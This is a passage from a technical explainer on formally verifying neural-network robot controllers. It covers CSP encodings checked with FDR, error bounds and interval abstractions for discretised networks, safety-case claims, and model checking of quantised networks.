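| `layerRes.1.1.1` | sends the hidden node's result, max(0, 1 + 0 + 0) = 1, to the output node |
| `nodeOut.2.1.1.1` | passes on the output node's only product, 1 × 1 = 1 |
| `layerRes.2.1.1` | sends the network's output, max(0, 1 + 0) = 1 |

Here both inputs arrive before the node passes on any product. In the earlier example, which followed the 2025 encoding, the first product came before the second input. The 2023 encoding runs the connections in parallel, so either order is possible.

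The trace contains a small error. The collator, as printed in the thesis, counts down, so it would accept the second product before the first. The order does not affect the result, because 0 + 1 equals 1 + 0 and nothing outside the network can observe the two events.

The model hides the internal events and renames the remaining three to match the RoboChart diagram, which gives the visible trace `anewError.in.1`, `adiff.in.0`, `angleOutputE.out.1`. The conventional controller uses the same events, so FDR can compare it with the network.

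### What refinement in both directions requires

FDR verified that a discretised network and the conventional angle controller refine each other. RoboTool generated the controller's CSP automatically, and the researchers wrote the network's CSP by hand.

Refinement in both directions means that the two processes have the same behaviours. The operators of CSP preserve refinement, so equivalent components are interchangeable inside any larger model. If FDR proves that both motors stop beyond the tilt limit with the conventional controller in place, the same holds with this discretised network.

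Neither Attala nor the 2023 paper by Attala and colleagues specifies whether the comparison used traces alone or also refusals and divergences. The omission matters less than usual here. A network that never produced an output would fail even a comparison of traces alone, because it would lack the traces in which the controller sends an output. A network that only sometimes got stuck could pass that comparison, but Attala separately checked that the network is deterministic, which rules out such a network.

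The comparison is exact, so it also restricts the controller's gains, P and D. Suppose FDR checked the network from the illustration. The thesis doesn't confirm this, but it is a reasonable inference, since Attala introduces those weights as a way "to enable model checking". Both processes must then send the same number for every pair of inputs:

P × e + D × d = max(0, e + d)

With e = 1 and d = 0, the left side is P and the right side is 1, so P must be 1. With e = 0 and d = 1, D must be 1 as well. The conventional controller therefore has to compute e + d.

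The set of values can't contain negative numbers either. If it contained −1, then for the inputs −1 and 0 the controller would send −1 and the network would send 0. FDR would report this difference as a counterexample three events long.

Sums that fall outside the set need a rule such as saturation, and both models must use the same rule. The smallest set that meets all these conditions is 0 and 1 with saturation. Both processes then send 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is a logical "or", which is much simpler than a balancing controller.

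It is unclear from the published accounts which values FDR used. The thesis leaves the gains P and D as symbols, and neither it nor the 2023 paper gives the range. The overview of the project's public repository, *robochart ann components*, lists CSP files for comparing the versions of the model, including one with the network "added manually", but it gives no gains or ranges. FDR cannot run a model whose constants have no values, so the researchers must have chosen some.

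The range needs no negative numbers, even though the robot can lean both ways, if the inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the 2025 paper assumes. Upright can then be a value in the middle. The network needs some such scaling anyway, because the ReLU on its output node prevents negative corrections. RoboChart's network component also accepts a linear activation function, which would allow negative corrections.

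The order of the inputs is another possible source of disagreement. In Attala's formal description, the conventional controller accepts the error first and the rate of change second. The 2023 network accepts them in either order. If FDR had compared the two on their own, the network would not have refined such a controller, because it would have had extra traces that begin with `adiff`. Something in the checked model probably fixed the order, perhaps the main state machine, which always sends the error first.

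### Which mistakes the comparison could reveal

A network of this shape can match any controller whose gains are non-negative whole numbers, provided the signals are also non-negative. It does so with P and D as the hidden node's weights, 1 as the output weight and 0 for both biases. Passing this kind of check therefore doesn't depend on training. The check tests whether the hand-written processes for nodes and layers behave like a controller once connected.

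The comparison could easily have failed. For example, the printed 2023 definition contains a wrong index, which FDR would detect after one or two events, whatever the weights are. Since the comparison passed, the files that FDR checked must have contained a correct version.

Some other mistakes go unnoticed when all the weights are 1 and all the biases are 0. Multiplying by 1 and adding 0 change nothing, and ReLU doesn't change non-negative numbers, so an encoding that omitted all three operations would still compute e + d and pass. A model with the two inputs swapped would also pass, because d + e equals e + d. Swapping the inputs is a realistic mistake, given the swapped sensor connections in the robot's own model.

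Unequal weights would let the comparison expose more errors with little extra work. With weights of 1 and 2 and gains of 1 and 2, both processes should compute e + 2d. A missing multiplication would give e + d, and swapped inputs would give 2e + d. A missing bias is harder to detect this way, because the controller's formula has no constant term to compare it with.

### Determinism and the order of events

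Attala also used FDR to support a later proof about the real-valued network. That proof uses a simplified model in which everything happens in a fixed order, whereas the CSP encoding allows the nodes of a layer to finish in any order. A layer of 32 nodes can finish in 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, different orders. The proof can ignore these orders only if they don't affect the output.

Determinism is the first part of the justification. Hiding events can make a deterministic process nondeterministic. For example, suppose a process offers the events `a` and `b`, and later sends 1 after `a` or 0 after `b`. While both events are visible, the environment chooses between them, and its choice determines which number is sent. Once they are hidden, the process makes the choice internally and may send either number. FDR found that hiding the network's internal events introduces no nondeterminism, even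 though they can occur in different orders.

The inputs need a separate argument because they remain visible. Attala added a wrapper process that accepts the inputs in any order but always passes them to the network in the same order. The wrapper changed neither the values of the outputs nor when they were available. A proof can therefore use a fixed input order, even if a real implementation receives the inputs in a different order.

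Attala then wrote a sequential version of the network. It stores all the inputs, then goes through the layers one node at a time, calculating each node's value directly from the stored inputs and sending it. Attala used FDR to show that this version is equivalent to the parallel one when an extra process forces the parallel network to send its results in ascending order of layer and node. Attala repeated the check "for a variety of input and layer sizes".

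That phrase points to a gap in the later proof. The theorem covers networks with any number of inputs, layers and nodes, but the step from the parallel network to the sequential one relies on FDR, and each FDR run checks only one size and one finite set of values. The rest of the argument uses algebraic laws that hold for every size. Closing the gap would require proving the equivalence in general, for instance by induction on the number of nodes and layers.

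There are good reasons to expect the equivalence to hold anyway. Signals only move forward through the layers, and each node waits for all its inputs, then calculates a result that depends only on them. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024), in their talk slides *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers*, attribute the absence of deadlock and divergence to this dataflow design, and determinism to the design together with the calculations in the nodes. These reasons apply to a network of any size.

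FDR found no divergence in the model. The thesis also argues that the sequential version cannot run forever without communicating, because its only repeating part has to perform an event before each repetition.

### Simulation with the trained weights

Attala built the Java simulation with JCSP, a library that provides CSP's processes and channels. The simulation uses the trained weights and has the same structure as the CSP encoding, so it also tests that structure.

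Each communication in JCSP has only one sender and one receiver, so JCSP has no direct equivalent of an event that reaches every node in a layer at once. Attala replaced the single event with a series of messages, one for each receiving node. To justify this, Attala modelled both schemes in CSP with three senders and three receivers. As before, FDR showed that each model refines the other, but only for this one size.

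Attala then compared the Java program with C++ and Python implementations of the same network, using 30,000 inputs evenly spaced across the scaled range. The largest difference among the three was 0.000001. A difference of this size is unsurprising, because the C++ version uses single-precision numbers, which are accurate to about seven digits, and compilers vary in how they handle arithmetic.

The simulation can reveal many of the errors that a network of ones and zeros would miss. For example, if the Java program omitted the output node's bias, most outputs would be wrong by about 0.108, more than 100,000 times the largest difference that Attala observed. A missing weight would also cause an obvious error.

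The 30,000 inputs test ReLU less thoroughly. If the scaled inputs lie between 0 and 1, the hidden node's total is always positive, so its ReLU never changes it. The output node's total is negative only when the error is below about 0.016 and the rate of change is also small. If the inputs form a square grid, this happens for a few dozen of them. Those are still enough to reveal a missing ReLU on the output node, because the result for two zero inputs would be −0.0144 instead of 0.

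All three programs calculate the same network, so their agreement doesn't show how closely the network follows P × e + D × d. Unlike a simulation, FDR covers every input in its model, but that model contains only a few numbers in place of the trained ones.

An earlier version of the Java program also included annotations in the Java Modelling Language, which specify conditions the program should satisfy. Verification tools can try to prove that the code meets these conditions, rather than only running it on examples.

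### How the researchers rate the check

In their 2023 paper, Attala and colleagues present the FDR result only as a "primary validation" of their CSP definitions. They discretised the network to make model checking feasible, but say that in general they need a method of proof that can handle real numbers. So the check gave them confidence in the encoding before they built a proof on it.

Attala gives model checking a slightly larger role. In the thesis, Attala mentions verifying discretised networks as one use of the CSP definitions, but also describes model checking as challenging even without a network that uses real numbers. This fits Baxter and Cavalcanti's experience with the general PID function. In the 2024 slides, Attala and colleagues list FDR4 under validation, and the proof assistant Isabelle and the solver Marabou under proof, though on another slide they include FDR4 among the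 tools for formally verifying networks.

By 2025, RoboTool could generate the CSP for a network automatically, so an engineer no longer had to write it by hand. Attala and colleagues still decided against FDR for their main task, which was to prove a limit on how far the real-valued network's output could differ from the conventional controller's. They wrote that FDR requires "a severe abstraction for scalability" and, because it cannot deal with real numbers, is "not suitable for our work here".

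## Theory: what carries over to the original network

The York researchers chose not to use FDR for a question about numbers. For questions about the order of events, a discretised network with very few values can replace the original without any loss.

### Event order is the same for all weights

In the definitions by Attala and colleagues, the only test in the processes for nodes and layers is the collator's check for whether any products are still to come. The result depends on the number of inputs, not on any value. ReLU treats negative numbers differently, but this affects only the number the collator sends. The next event is on `layerRes` whether the total is −3 or 3.

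FDR's graph of the network has a separate branch for each value, but all these branches lead to the same channel and differ only in the numbers on the arrows. *Relating Data Independent Trace Checks in CSP with UNITY Reachability* (Wang, Roscoe and Lazić, 2004) describes having a separate branch for each value as often the only way to include data in such a check.

Suppose a discretised network has the same layers and nodes as the original. Each process in the discretised network starts at the same line of its definition as its counterpart in the original. An input accepts any value, an output sends exactly one value, and no test depends on a value. The two networks can therefore use the same channels next, and whichever channel they use, matching processes will again be at the same line afterwards. Repeating this step shows that both networks can use exactly the same sequences of channels,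 whatever their weights.

If the original could deadlock, the discretised network would deadlock after the same sequence of channels. Likewise, if one network could diverge, by performing hidden events endlessly, so could the other. Determinism needs a further argument because it also concerns values, and the same inputs must always lead to the same outputs. Each node calculates a function of its inputs, so it has only one possible result, provided that the order of the additions is fixed or makes no difference. The order makes no difference with real numbers, and the collator fixes it in a discretised network.

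In an example from Attala, changing the weights and biases changes only the values in the trace. A layer of two nodes receives two inputs, both 1, and all its weights and biases are 2. Apart from the events inside the nodes, the trace has four events. The two inputs arrive, and then each node sends 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 = 6. If all the weights and biases were 3, each node would send 9 instead, and nothing else in these four events would change.

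The argument holds only if the original and discretised networks have the same layers and nodes, so a check on a network with two inputs doesn't cover one with ten. The discretised arithmetic must also produce a result in every case, for example by saturation. Otherwise the discretised network could get stuck where the original would continue.

The weights don't affect the order, so a modeller can set them all to 0 and let each signal carry only the value 0. While ten inputs are arriving, each is then either missing or present, so there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, compared with more than a million when each signal could carry three values.

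### Data independence

This reasoning resembles data independence, which Lazić and Roscoe studied in depth for CSP. Under the definition that Wang and colleagues use, a data-independent program can copy values but can examine them only by testing whether two are equal. According to the University of Oxford, checking a data-independent program against a data-independent specification for every possible data type reduces to checking a finite number of finite cases.

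The reason is that the names of the values don't matter. A simple buffer is

```
BUF = in?x -> out!x -> BUF
```

Swapping the names 0 and 1 everywhere in a buffer gives the same buffer, so only the number of values can make a difference. The swap doesn't work for a node that adds, because a node that calculates 0 + 0 = 0 would then have to calculate 1 + 1 = 1. The theory therefore does not cover a network's values.

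Even a data-independent program may pass with one number of values and fail with another. Wang and colleagues mention a specification and an implementation for which refinement holds exactly when the number of values is odd. They avoid such cases by putting conditions on the specification, and say that most natural specifications meet these conditions or need only small changes to do so.

The theory can sometimes also allow functions from the data to a known finite type, such as true or false. This would cover a test like "is this value above 0.3?" but not a weighted sum, because its result is another number that the next layer uses in its own arithmetic.

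For event order, though, the network meets a stricter condition than data independence because it doesn't even test values for equality, so a single value per signal is enough.

### Software that branches on the output

The rest of the robot's software may well test the network's output. Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1, and a single node:

output = ReLU(0.6x + 0.3y + 0.1)

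Rounding its weights and bias to whole numbers gives 1, 0 and 0, so the discretised network outputs x. Suppose the software treats outputs between 0.2 and 0.8 as doubtful and asks for another sensor reading:

```
USE = out?v -> if v > 0.2 and v < 0.8
               then recheck -> USE
               else motor!v -> USE
```

Suppose also that `recheck` needs a second process to take part, and the programmer forgot to write that process. The software then deadlocks the first time it gets a doubtful output. If both inputs can only be 0 or 1, the discretised network outputs only 0 or 1, so the software never tries `recheck` and FDR finds no deadlock. But the original network outputs 0.4 for x = 0 and y = 1, which is doubtful, so the software deadlocks.

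A modeller can repair the check by replacing the test with an internal choice, so that the model may take either branch whatever the value is. This model permits everything the real software can do, so if it has no deadlock, neither does the software with the original network, whatever the network's weights are. However, FDR may report a deadlock in a branch that the original network's outputs never trigger.

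*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) studies a cruise control network that chooses one of three actions: brake, keep the current speed relative to the car in front, or accelerate. The network has an output for each action and selects one by comparing them. For inputs on the boundary between two actions, even an infinitesimal error can change the decision, so the paper examines where the behaviour changes instead of whether it does.

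The balancing robot's 30-degree cut-off doesn't cause this problem, because the software tests the tilt reading from the sensors. In the software model, the sensors may deliver any value at any time, whatever the network did in the previous cycle.

### A pass on four points

Let the specification for the example network be "output x". The discretised network passes this check at all four combinations of 0 and 1, but the original agrees with the specification at only one of them:

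| x | y | Specification | Discretised network | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The largest error is 0.4, at (0, 1). This is also the largest error anywhere in the square, since the difference between the original and the specification is −0.4x + 0.3y + 0.1.

Many other networks round to the same three numbers. One is ReLU(0.6x + 0.45y + 0.45), which outputs 0.9 at (0, 1), where the specification requires 0. Another is ReLU(x), which is always right. All of them pass the same check, so an engineer cannot use the result to tell a good network from a bad one.

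Checking a network only at selected inputs can miss errors even when rounding doesn't change the network. The weight and bias in ReLU(2x − 1) are whole numbers, so rounding leaves them unchanged. The network outputs 0 for x = 0 and 1 for x = 1, as the specification requires. But at x = 0.5, which isn't checked, it outputs 0 instead of the required 0.5.

With steps of 1/16, each input has 17 values and the check covers 17 × 17 = 289 points. The weights 0.6 and 0.3 become 10/16 and 5/16, and the bias 0.1 becomes 2/16. The check now fails, as it should. If the model rounds and saturates only once, after adding all the terms, the network's output differs from the specification at 250 of the 289 points. The largest difference is 7/16 (0.4375), for example at (0, 1).

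### A bound on the error

A check on the grid can support a statement about the original if we add up everything that could differ between the two. Write N for the original network, D for the formula of the discretised network and S for the specification. For any input p in the square, let g be the nearest grid point. Then

|N(p) − S(p)| ≤ |N(p) − D(p)| + |D(p) − D(g)| + |S(p) − S(g)| + |D(g) − S(g)|

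because the right-hand side goes from N(p) to S(p) in four steps, and a detour can't be shorter than the direct distance.

The first term is the effect of changing the weights and bias. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, and neither input exceeds 1, so this term is at most the sum of the changes. For the whole-number network, the sum is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8.

The next two terms allow for points off the grid. With a step of 1, the nearest grid point is at most 0.5 away in each direction. Both D and S equal x, so each changes by at most 0.5 over that distance.

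FDR found no difference at the four points, so the last term is 0 and the bound is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.8. This bound is useless, because the specification and the original network both stay between 0 and 1, so they cannot differ by more than 1.

The finer grid needs one more term, because its model rounds the output by up to half a step. Saturation adds nothing, because the original network's output never leaves the range.

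| Source of error | Whole numbers | Steps of 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights and bias | 0.8 | 0.0625 |
| Change of the network between grid points | 0.5 | 0.0293 |
| Change of the specification between grid points | 0.5 | 0.0313 |
| Rounding of the output | 0 | 0.0313 |
| Largest difference on the grid | 0 | 0.4375 |
| Bound | 1.8 | 0.592 |
| Actual largest error | 0.4 | 0.4 |

FDR reports only that an exact comparison fails, not the figure 0.4375. To find that figure, the modeller has to loosen the specification to allow a difference of one step, then two, and so on, until the check passes at seven.

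The bound is still well above the actual error because it adds up worst cases that can't all happen at the same input. Even if the comparison on the finer grid had passed exactly, the other four terms would allow an error of about 0.154. A network of this size whose weights fit no grid exactly would need steps of about 1/300, or 90,601 points, to keep those four terms below 0.01. FDR can easily handle that many points, but ten inputs with the same step would give about 6 × 10²⁴.

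In a network with several layers, errors from one layer pass through the next. If no signal entering a layer is off by more than e, then no signal leaving it is off by more than

A × e + B × M + c

A is the largest sum of the absolute weights into any one node, and B is the corresponding sum for the changes in the weights. M is the size of the largest signal that enters the layer in the discretised network, and c is the largest change in a bias. Rounding the signals adds further error. When A is 2, an error from the first layer can grow by a factor of 512 over nine further layers.

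For the balancing robot, replacing the trained weights with ones and the biases with zeros, as in the York illustration, gives a bound of 1.22 after the hidden node and 1.53 at the output. The trained network's output stays between 0 and 1, so this bound is also too large to be informative. Tests of how often two networks disagree usually give more encouraging results, but they cover only the inputs tested.

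### Replaying a failure

When a check fails, FDR returns a trace, and an engineer can run the original network on the inputs in that trace. On the grid with steps of 1/16, FDR might return the trace in which x is 0, y is 1 and the output is 7/16. The original network outputs 0.4 for these inputs, but the specification requires 0, so the original network also violates the specification.

FDR could instead return the trace with x = 0.625 and y = 0.5, because both traces have three events and FDR only guarantees that no shorter counterexample exists. For this input, the discretised network's total is 0.671875, which rounds to 0.6875. The original network outputs exactly 0.625, as the specification requires, so the counterexample is spurious. The original network may still have a real fault, so the engineer has to exclude that input or use a finer grid, then rerun the check.

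If the rest of the software branches on the network's output, the replay has to include that software, because it may take a different branch with the original network than with the discretised one. After that, the trace no longer describes what the robot's software would do. If nothing branches on the output, a deadlock in the model is always a deadlock in the original software, and only the numbers in the trace may differ.

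When the model checker finds no violation, there is no counterexample to replay on the original network. The result covers every input in the model, but without a bound on the discretisation error, it can't be carried over to the original. A coarse discretised network can therefore be a way to look for faults with little computation, even when it can't be used to prove that there are none.

### Letting the model output a range

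A successful check of the model would carry over to the original network if the model allowed every output that the original can produce. Roscoe and Antonino list systematic abstraction among the techniques for applying CSP to larger systems. Here, systematic abstraction means dividing the inputs into cells and computing, for each cell, an interval that contains every output the original network can produce from inputs in that cell.

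For the example network, we can divide each input's range in half. When x and y are both between 0 and 0.5, the smallest output is 0.1, at (0, 0), and the largest is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.55, at (0.5, 0.5). The other cells work the same way:

| x | y | Outputs of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.55 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.85 |
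| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.55 to 1 |

The model needs only two values per signal, `low` for 0 to 0.5 and `high` for 0.5 to 1. In CSP:

```
NET = x?a -> y?b -> (|~| c : cover(a,b) @ out!c -> NET)
```

The function `cover` returns the output values whose ranges together contain the interval for that cell, and the model makes an internal choice among them. For two low inputs, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.55, so the model may output either `low` or `high`. For two high inputs, it must output `high`.

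For any real inputs, `NET` can output a value whose range contains the original network's output. The original therefore refines `NET` when its values are replaced by their ranges. CSP's operators preserve refinement, so if the whole software model meets its specification with `NET`, it also meets it with the original network. The rest of the model must also allow for the ranges. For example, if the software compares the output with 0.3, the value `low` doesn't determine the result, so the model must permit both branches.

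The specification has to change in the opposite direction. Suppose the requirement is that the output stays within 0.5 of x. When x is `low`, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and only outputs in that same range are acceptable for every such x. So the specification may allow only the output `low`. If the modeller also widened the specification, for example to allow every output that is acceptable for *some* x in the range, a pass would no longer prove the requirement.

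Sound intervals cause false alarms when the cells are too large. With two ranges per input, three of the four cells fail this check, although the original network's error never exceeds 0.4. The first cell fails because its interval reaches 0.55, which the specification forbids when x is 0, but the original network outputs 0.55 only when x is 0.5. With six ranges per input, all 36 cells pass. For cells of width w, the largest error that the intervals allow is 0.4 + 0.6w. With 16 ranges per input, that is 0.4375, compared with 0.592 from the error bound on a grid of about the same size.

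It is also harder to judge whether a failure is real, because each cell contains infinitely many inputs. Trying one of them on the original network may reveal a fault, but if it doesn't, another input in the cell still could.

Larger networks need a program to calculate the intervals. The simplest method works through the network one layer at a time. To calculate the smallest total at a node, it uses the lower end of each signal's range where the weight is positive and the upper end where the weight is negative. The resulting intervals always contain the true values but can be much too wide, because the method ignores how signals depend on each other. For example, if two nodes both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next node subtracts one output from the other, the true result is 0, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1.

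Another option is to allow the same margin, δ, around every output. Teuber and colleagues do this to carry a proof from a real-valued network to a fixed-point version, which stores each number as a whole multiple of a small fixed unit. They first prove that the system stays safe even if an opponent shifts the network's output by up to δ. The tool Daisy then generates fixed-point code and guarantees that its rounding error stays within δ.

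In the simplest example, a formula replaces the network and sets the speed of a robot driving towards a wall. The proof allowed an error of 0.25. A 32-bit version had a worst-case error of about 0.000005, far smaller than necessary, so Daisy could reduce the numbers to at most 17 bits. This cut the running time from 68 clock cycles to 30.

Some specifications leave no room for a margin. If the robot can move only towards the wall and has almost reached it, any extra speed causes a crash, however small δ is. Braking earlier doesn't help, since repeated errors can still push the robot forward. No network can pass such a check. Letting the robot reverse solved this. An existing cruise control model had a similar flaw, as it was safe only if the car could apply its maximum braking exactly. It was revised before the network was checked.

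### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work for RoboChart models. At the lowest levels of the paper's argument, a claim that the software implements a requirement rests on a claim that a particular method verified it, which rests on the tool's result.

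The evidence their program adds to the case consists of the method, the claim it supports and a result of true or false. It contains no counterexamples, so an engineer has to look for the trace in FDR after a failure. They assume that an engineer reviews the finished case before it goes to the certification authority.

This process would put the same result, "true" from FDR, in the case for both the four-point check above and a check with sound intervals. The difference between the two checks has to appear elsewhere in the argument. Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram notation that Yan and colleagues use, has separate elements for context and assumptions, where an engineer can record the set of values, the range of the inputs and the error bound.

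The claim a result supports depends on whether the requirement concerns the order of events, their values, or both. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses FDR to check a nuclear inspection robot, and one of its requirements is that the appropriate speed command follows each radiation reading. If a network chose the speed, checking a discretised version could show that a command always follows a reading, but whether the speed is appropriate would depend on the original network's output values.

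| Result | What the case may claim about the original | What it should also record |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on event order | The property holds for any weights | That the layers match, and that no software branches on the output or the model allows every branch |
| Pass on values without an error bound | Nothing about its outputs | That the check tested only the model |
| Pass on values with an error bound | Its output is within the bound of the specification | The range of the inputs and the calculation of the bound |
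| Pass with intervals | The property holds for all inputs in the range | The method for calculating the intervals and the change to the specification |
| Failure that the original reproduces | It violates the requirement | The inputs that cause the violation |
| Failure that the original does not reproduce | Nothing yet | The reason for the difference and the next check |

When a requirement is that the software can reach a certain state, a pass produces the trace instead of a failure. For example, Yan and colleagues check that an industrial painting robot's software can reach the state in which it regulates the voltage. A single trace is enough to show this, and an engineer could replay it on an original network. If a discretised model can't reach the state, the original might still reach it through an output that the model lacks.

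The record should also state which version of refinement was checked. Another requirement for the painting robot is that the software sets the target voltage to 0 when the 24-volt supply is off. The generated check forbids other events until this happens, but it compares only traces. Software that froze when the supply went off would also pass, so the check doesn't prove that the voltage is ever set to 0.

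Engineers can sometimes avoid discretisation. The safety monitor of an underwater vehicle in the same work has real-valued parameters, which FDR can't handle directly, so the proof that it never deadlocks uses the proof assistant Isabelle. A claim about real numbers needs another step before it covers the code on the robot, because that code rounds its results. The margin δ of Teuber and colleagues is one way to provide that step.

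A proof about event order remains valid after retraining as long as the layers stay the same and the rest of the software meets the condition on branches. But engineers have to recalculate error bounds and intervals every time the weights change, and then repeat the checks that depend on them.

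## Experiments with low-precision networks: cost of checking and agreement with the original

Engineers also round a network's numbers to make it run faster and use less energy, because small processors handle short whole numbers more efficiently than floating-point numbers. Many devices therefore run a quantised network, usually with 8-bit integers. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the example of the Autopilot computer in Tesla's cars, which runs 8-bit networks.

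A quantised network has a finite set of possible weights and signals, like the discretised networks in FDR models. But those networks only approximate the one that the device runs, whereas a quantised network is the one it runs. Researchers have checked quantised networks with hundreds of nodes and at many precisions, which gives evidence on how much computation an exact check takes and how often a result at one precision holds at another.

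### The balancing network in 8 bits

Most of these studies use fixed-point numbers. With F fractional bits, the unit is 1/2ᶠ. An 8-bit format with six fractional bits has steps of 1/64 and a range from −2 to just under 2. In the scheme that Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner use in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, a node computes

y = max(0, min(M, b + ⌊(w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ) / 2ᶠ⌋))

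Here every letter stands for a whole number, M is the largest signal allowed, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ cut off the fraction.

In this format, the trained weights of the balancing robot's network become 79, 9 and 48 (in units of 1/64), and the biases become 8 and −7. The inputs from the earlier example, 0.5 and 0.2, become 32 and 13. The hidden node computes

8 + ⌊(79 × 32 + 9 × 13) / 64⌋ = 8 + 41 = 49

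and the output node computes

−7 + ⌊48 × 49 / 64⌋ = −7 + 36 = 29

The result is 29/64, or about 0.453, where the original network outputs 0.463.

When both inputs are 1, the same calculation gives 65/64, or about 1.016, whereas the original network's output stays below 1. This quantised version therefore violates the property "the output never exceeds 1", which holds for the original. If an engineer proved the property for the original and then converted the network, the proof would be valid but would not apply to the converted program.

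Whether a low-precision network meets its specification can depend on the rounding rule as well as the number of bits. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that computes ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y) and must output at least 2.7. For x = 0.749 and y = 0.498, the exact output is 2.745. With six fractional bits, cutting off the extra digits turns the inputs into 47/64 and 31/64, and the output falls to about 2.69, which is too low. Rounding to the nearest 1/64 instead gives 48/64 and 32/64, and the output is 2.75, which meets the requirement.

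### How long an exact check takes

Giacobbe and colleagues developed the first complete method for checking quantised networks, one that either finds a violation or proves that none exists. They write every multiplication, addition and cut-off as a formula about fixed-length binary numbers, which they pass to the solver Boolector.

Their main test network reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small greyscale images. It has 784 inputs, one per pixel, hidden layers of 64 and 32 nodes, and 10 outputs. The property checked was robustness, meaning that the network must still choose the right digit if no pixel changes by more than 1 (or by more than 2, for a third of the 300 images). A change of at most 1 leaves up to three values for each pixel, so a single image can have up to 3⁷⁸⁴ versions, a number with 375 digits. FDR could never list them all, but a solver can rule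 out large groups of inputs at once.

| Bits | Median time per image |
|---|---|
| 6 | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| 8 | 3 hours 41 minutes |
| 9 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 10 | 8 hours 58 minutes |

These times depended on a small change to the formula, which split each node's sum of products repeatedly into halves. Adding the products from left to right, as a processor does, gives the same total but produces a long chain of additions. With that chain, Boolector finished in time only on the 6-bit network. Three other solvers ran out of time or memory even at 6 bits.

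In the preprint of the same paper, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019) report that the experiment took a total of 8,009 hours of processor time, and that Reluplex, which treats the values as real numbers, solved most of the same problems almost instantly.

Restricting a network to a small set of values makes it possible to check with FDR, but can make it harder to check with a solver. Solvers work well on the sloping linear pieces of a real-valued ReLU network. Rounding replaces each of these pieces with flat steps, and the number of steps can grow exponentially.

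Henzinger and colleagues made the method much faster. Before calling the solver, their program calculates an interval for every signal, much like the layer-by-layer intervals described earlier. If the interval for a node's total contains only positive values, for example, the formula needs no case for negative totals. The program also gives each variable only as many bits as its interval requires and reuses multiplications that several nodes share.

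They compared the new method with the earlier one on a 6-bit network with the same layer sizes. With pixel changes of up to 2, the earlier method finished checking 20% of the MNIST images and the new one 95%. With changes of up to 4, the earlier method finished 1% and the new one 56%. The median time fell from about 47 minutes to 5 seconds, but each median covers only the images that the method finished, so the earlier method's median leaves out its hardest images. Nearly all of the gain came from using intervals to remove cases. Without this step, the program solved 88 problems instead of 318, while switching off either of the other two techniques reduced that total by at most three.

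### A hardness proof that needs very long numbers

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that checking quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, whereas the usual problem for real-valued ReLU networks is NP-complete. They present this as part of the reason quantised networks take longer to check.

The proof starts from a logical formula in which each variable is marked "for all" or "there exists". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. If k variables are marked "for all", their values have 2ᵏ combinations, and the proof packs one bit for each into a single signal of 2ᵏ bits. The description of the network stays short because it only has to state the signal's length, and a length of 1,024 bits takes 11 binary digits to write.

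No robot uses signals like that. If the signal length is fixed at 8 bits, anyone can confirm a violation by running the network once on the input that causes it, so the problem is in NP. The theorem therefore can't explain why Boolector took hours on networks with 6 to 10 bits, and the staircases seem a better explanation. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that their proof uses a specification language more expressive than most real properties require.

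### Checking the program's code

Sena and colleagues checked the network's source code with ESBMC, a model checker for C programs that turns the code into a formula and passes it to a solver. The user replaces each arithmetic operation with a function that imitates fixed-point arithmetic. An `assume` statement restricts the inputs, and an `assert` statement states the property to be checked.

ESBMC isn't specific to neural networks, so it could in principle also check the code around the network. But this study covers only the network's code, running in a single thread. It includes nothing equivalent to the events and parallel processes that the York researchers model in CSP.

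The two main test networks were small. One identifies iris flowers from four measurements and has seven hidden nodes and three outputs. The other recognises vowels in images of 5 × 5 pixels and has hidden layers of ten and four nodes and five outputs. Checking times varied by six orders of magnitude. They tended to rise as the number of bits increased to about 15, then showed no general trend. Giacobbe and colleagues, by contrast, saw a steady increase with each bit between 6 and 10 bits.

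A larger test used 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 hidden nodes. ESBMC proved one property for all of them, while Marabou ran out of time on 13. The fixed-point format had 32 bits, but 28 of them went to the sign and the whole part of each number to prevent overflow. The remaining four bits gave steps of 1/16, the same as in the 8-bit digit-recognition network of Giacobbe and colleagues. The proof holds for the fixed-point networks, and the study does not bound how far they differ from the originals.

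The two small networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. These functions are slow to check, so Sena and colleagues replaced them with look-up tables whose entries are 0.01 apart. In the 32-bit version of the iris network, numbers are less than 0.00000002 apart, so the table is by far the coarsest part of the calculation. A pass is exact only if the device uses the same table. Sena and colleagues replayed the counterexamples in a program without the table and confirmed that they were all real, but a pass can't be checked this way because it produces no counterexample.

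Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that software verifiers have trouble with the scale and complexity of neural network code. Two of them, Cordeiro and Manino, also worked on the ESBMC study.

### Noise in whole percentages

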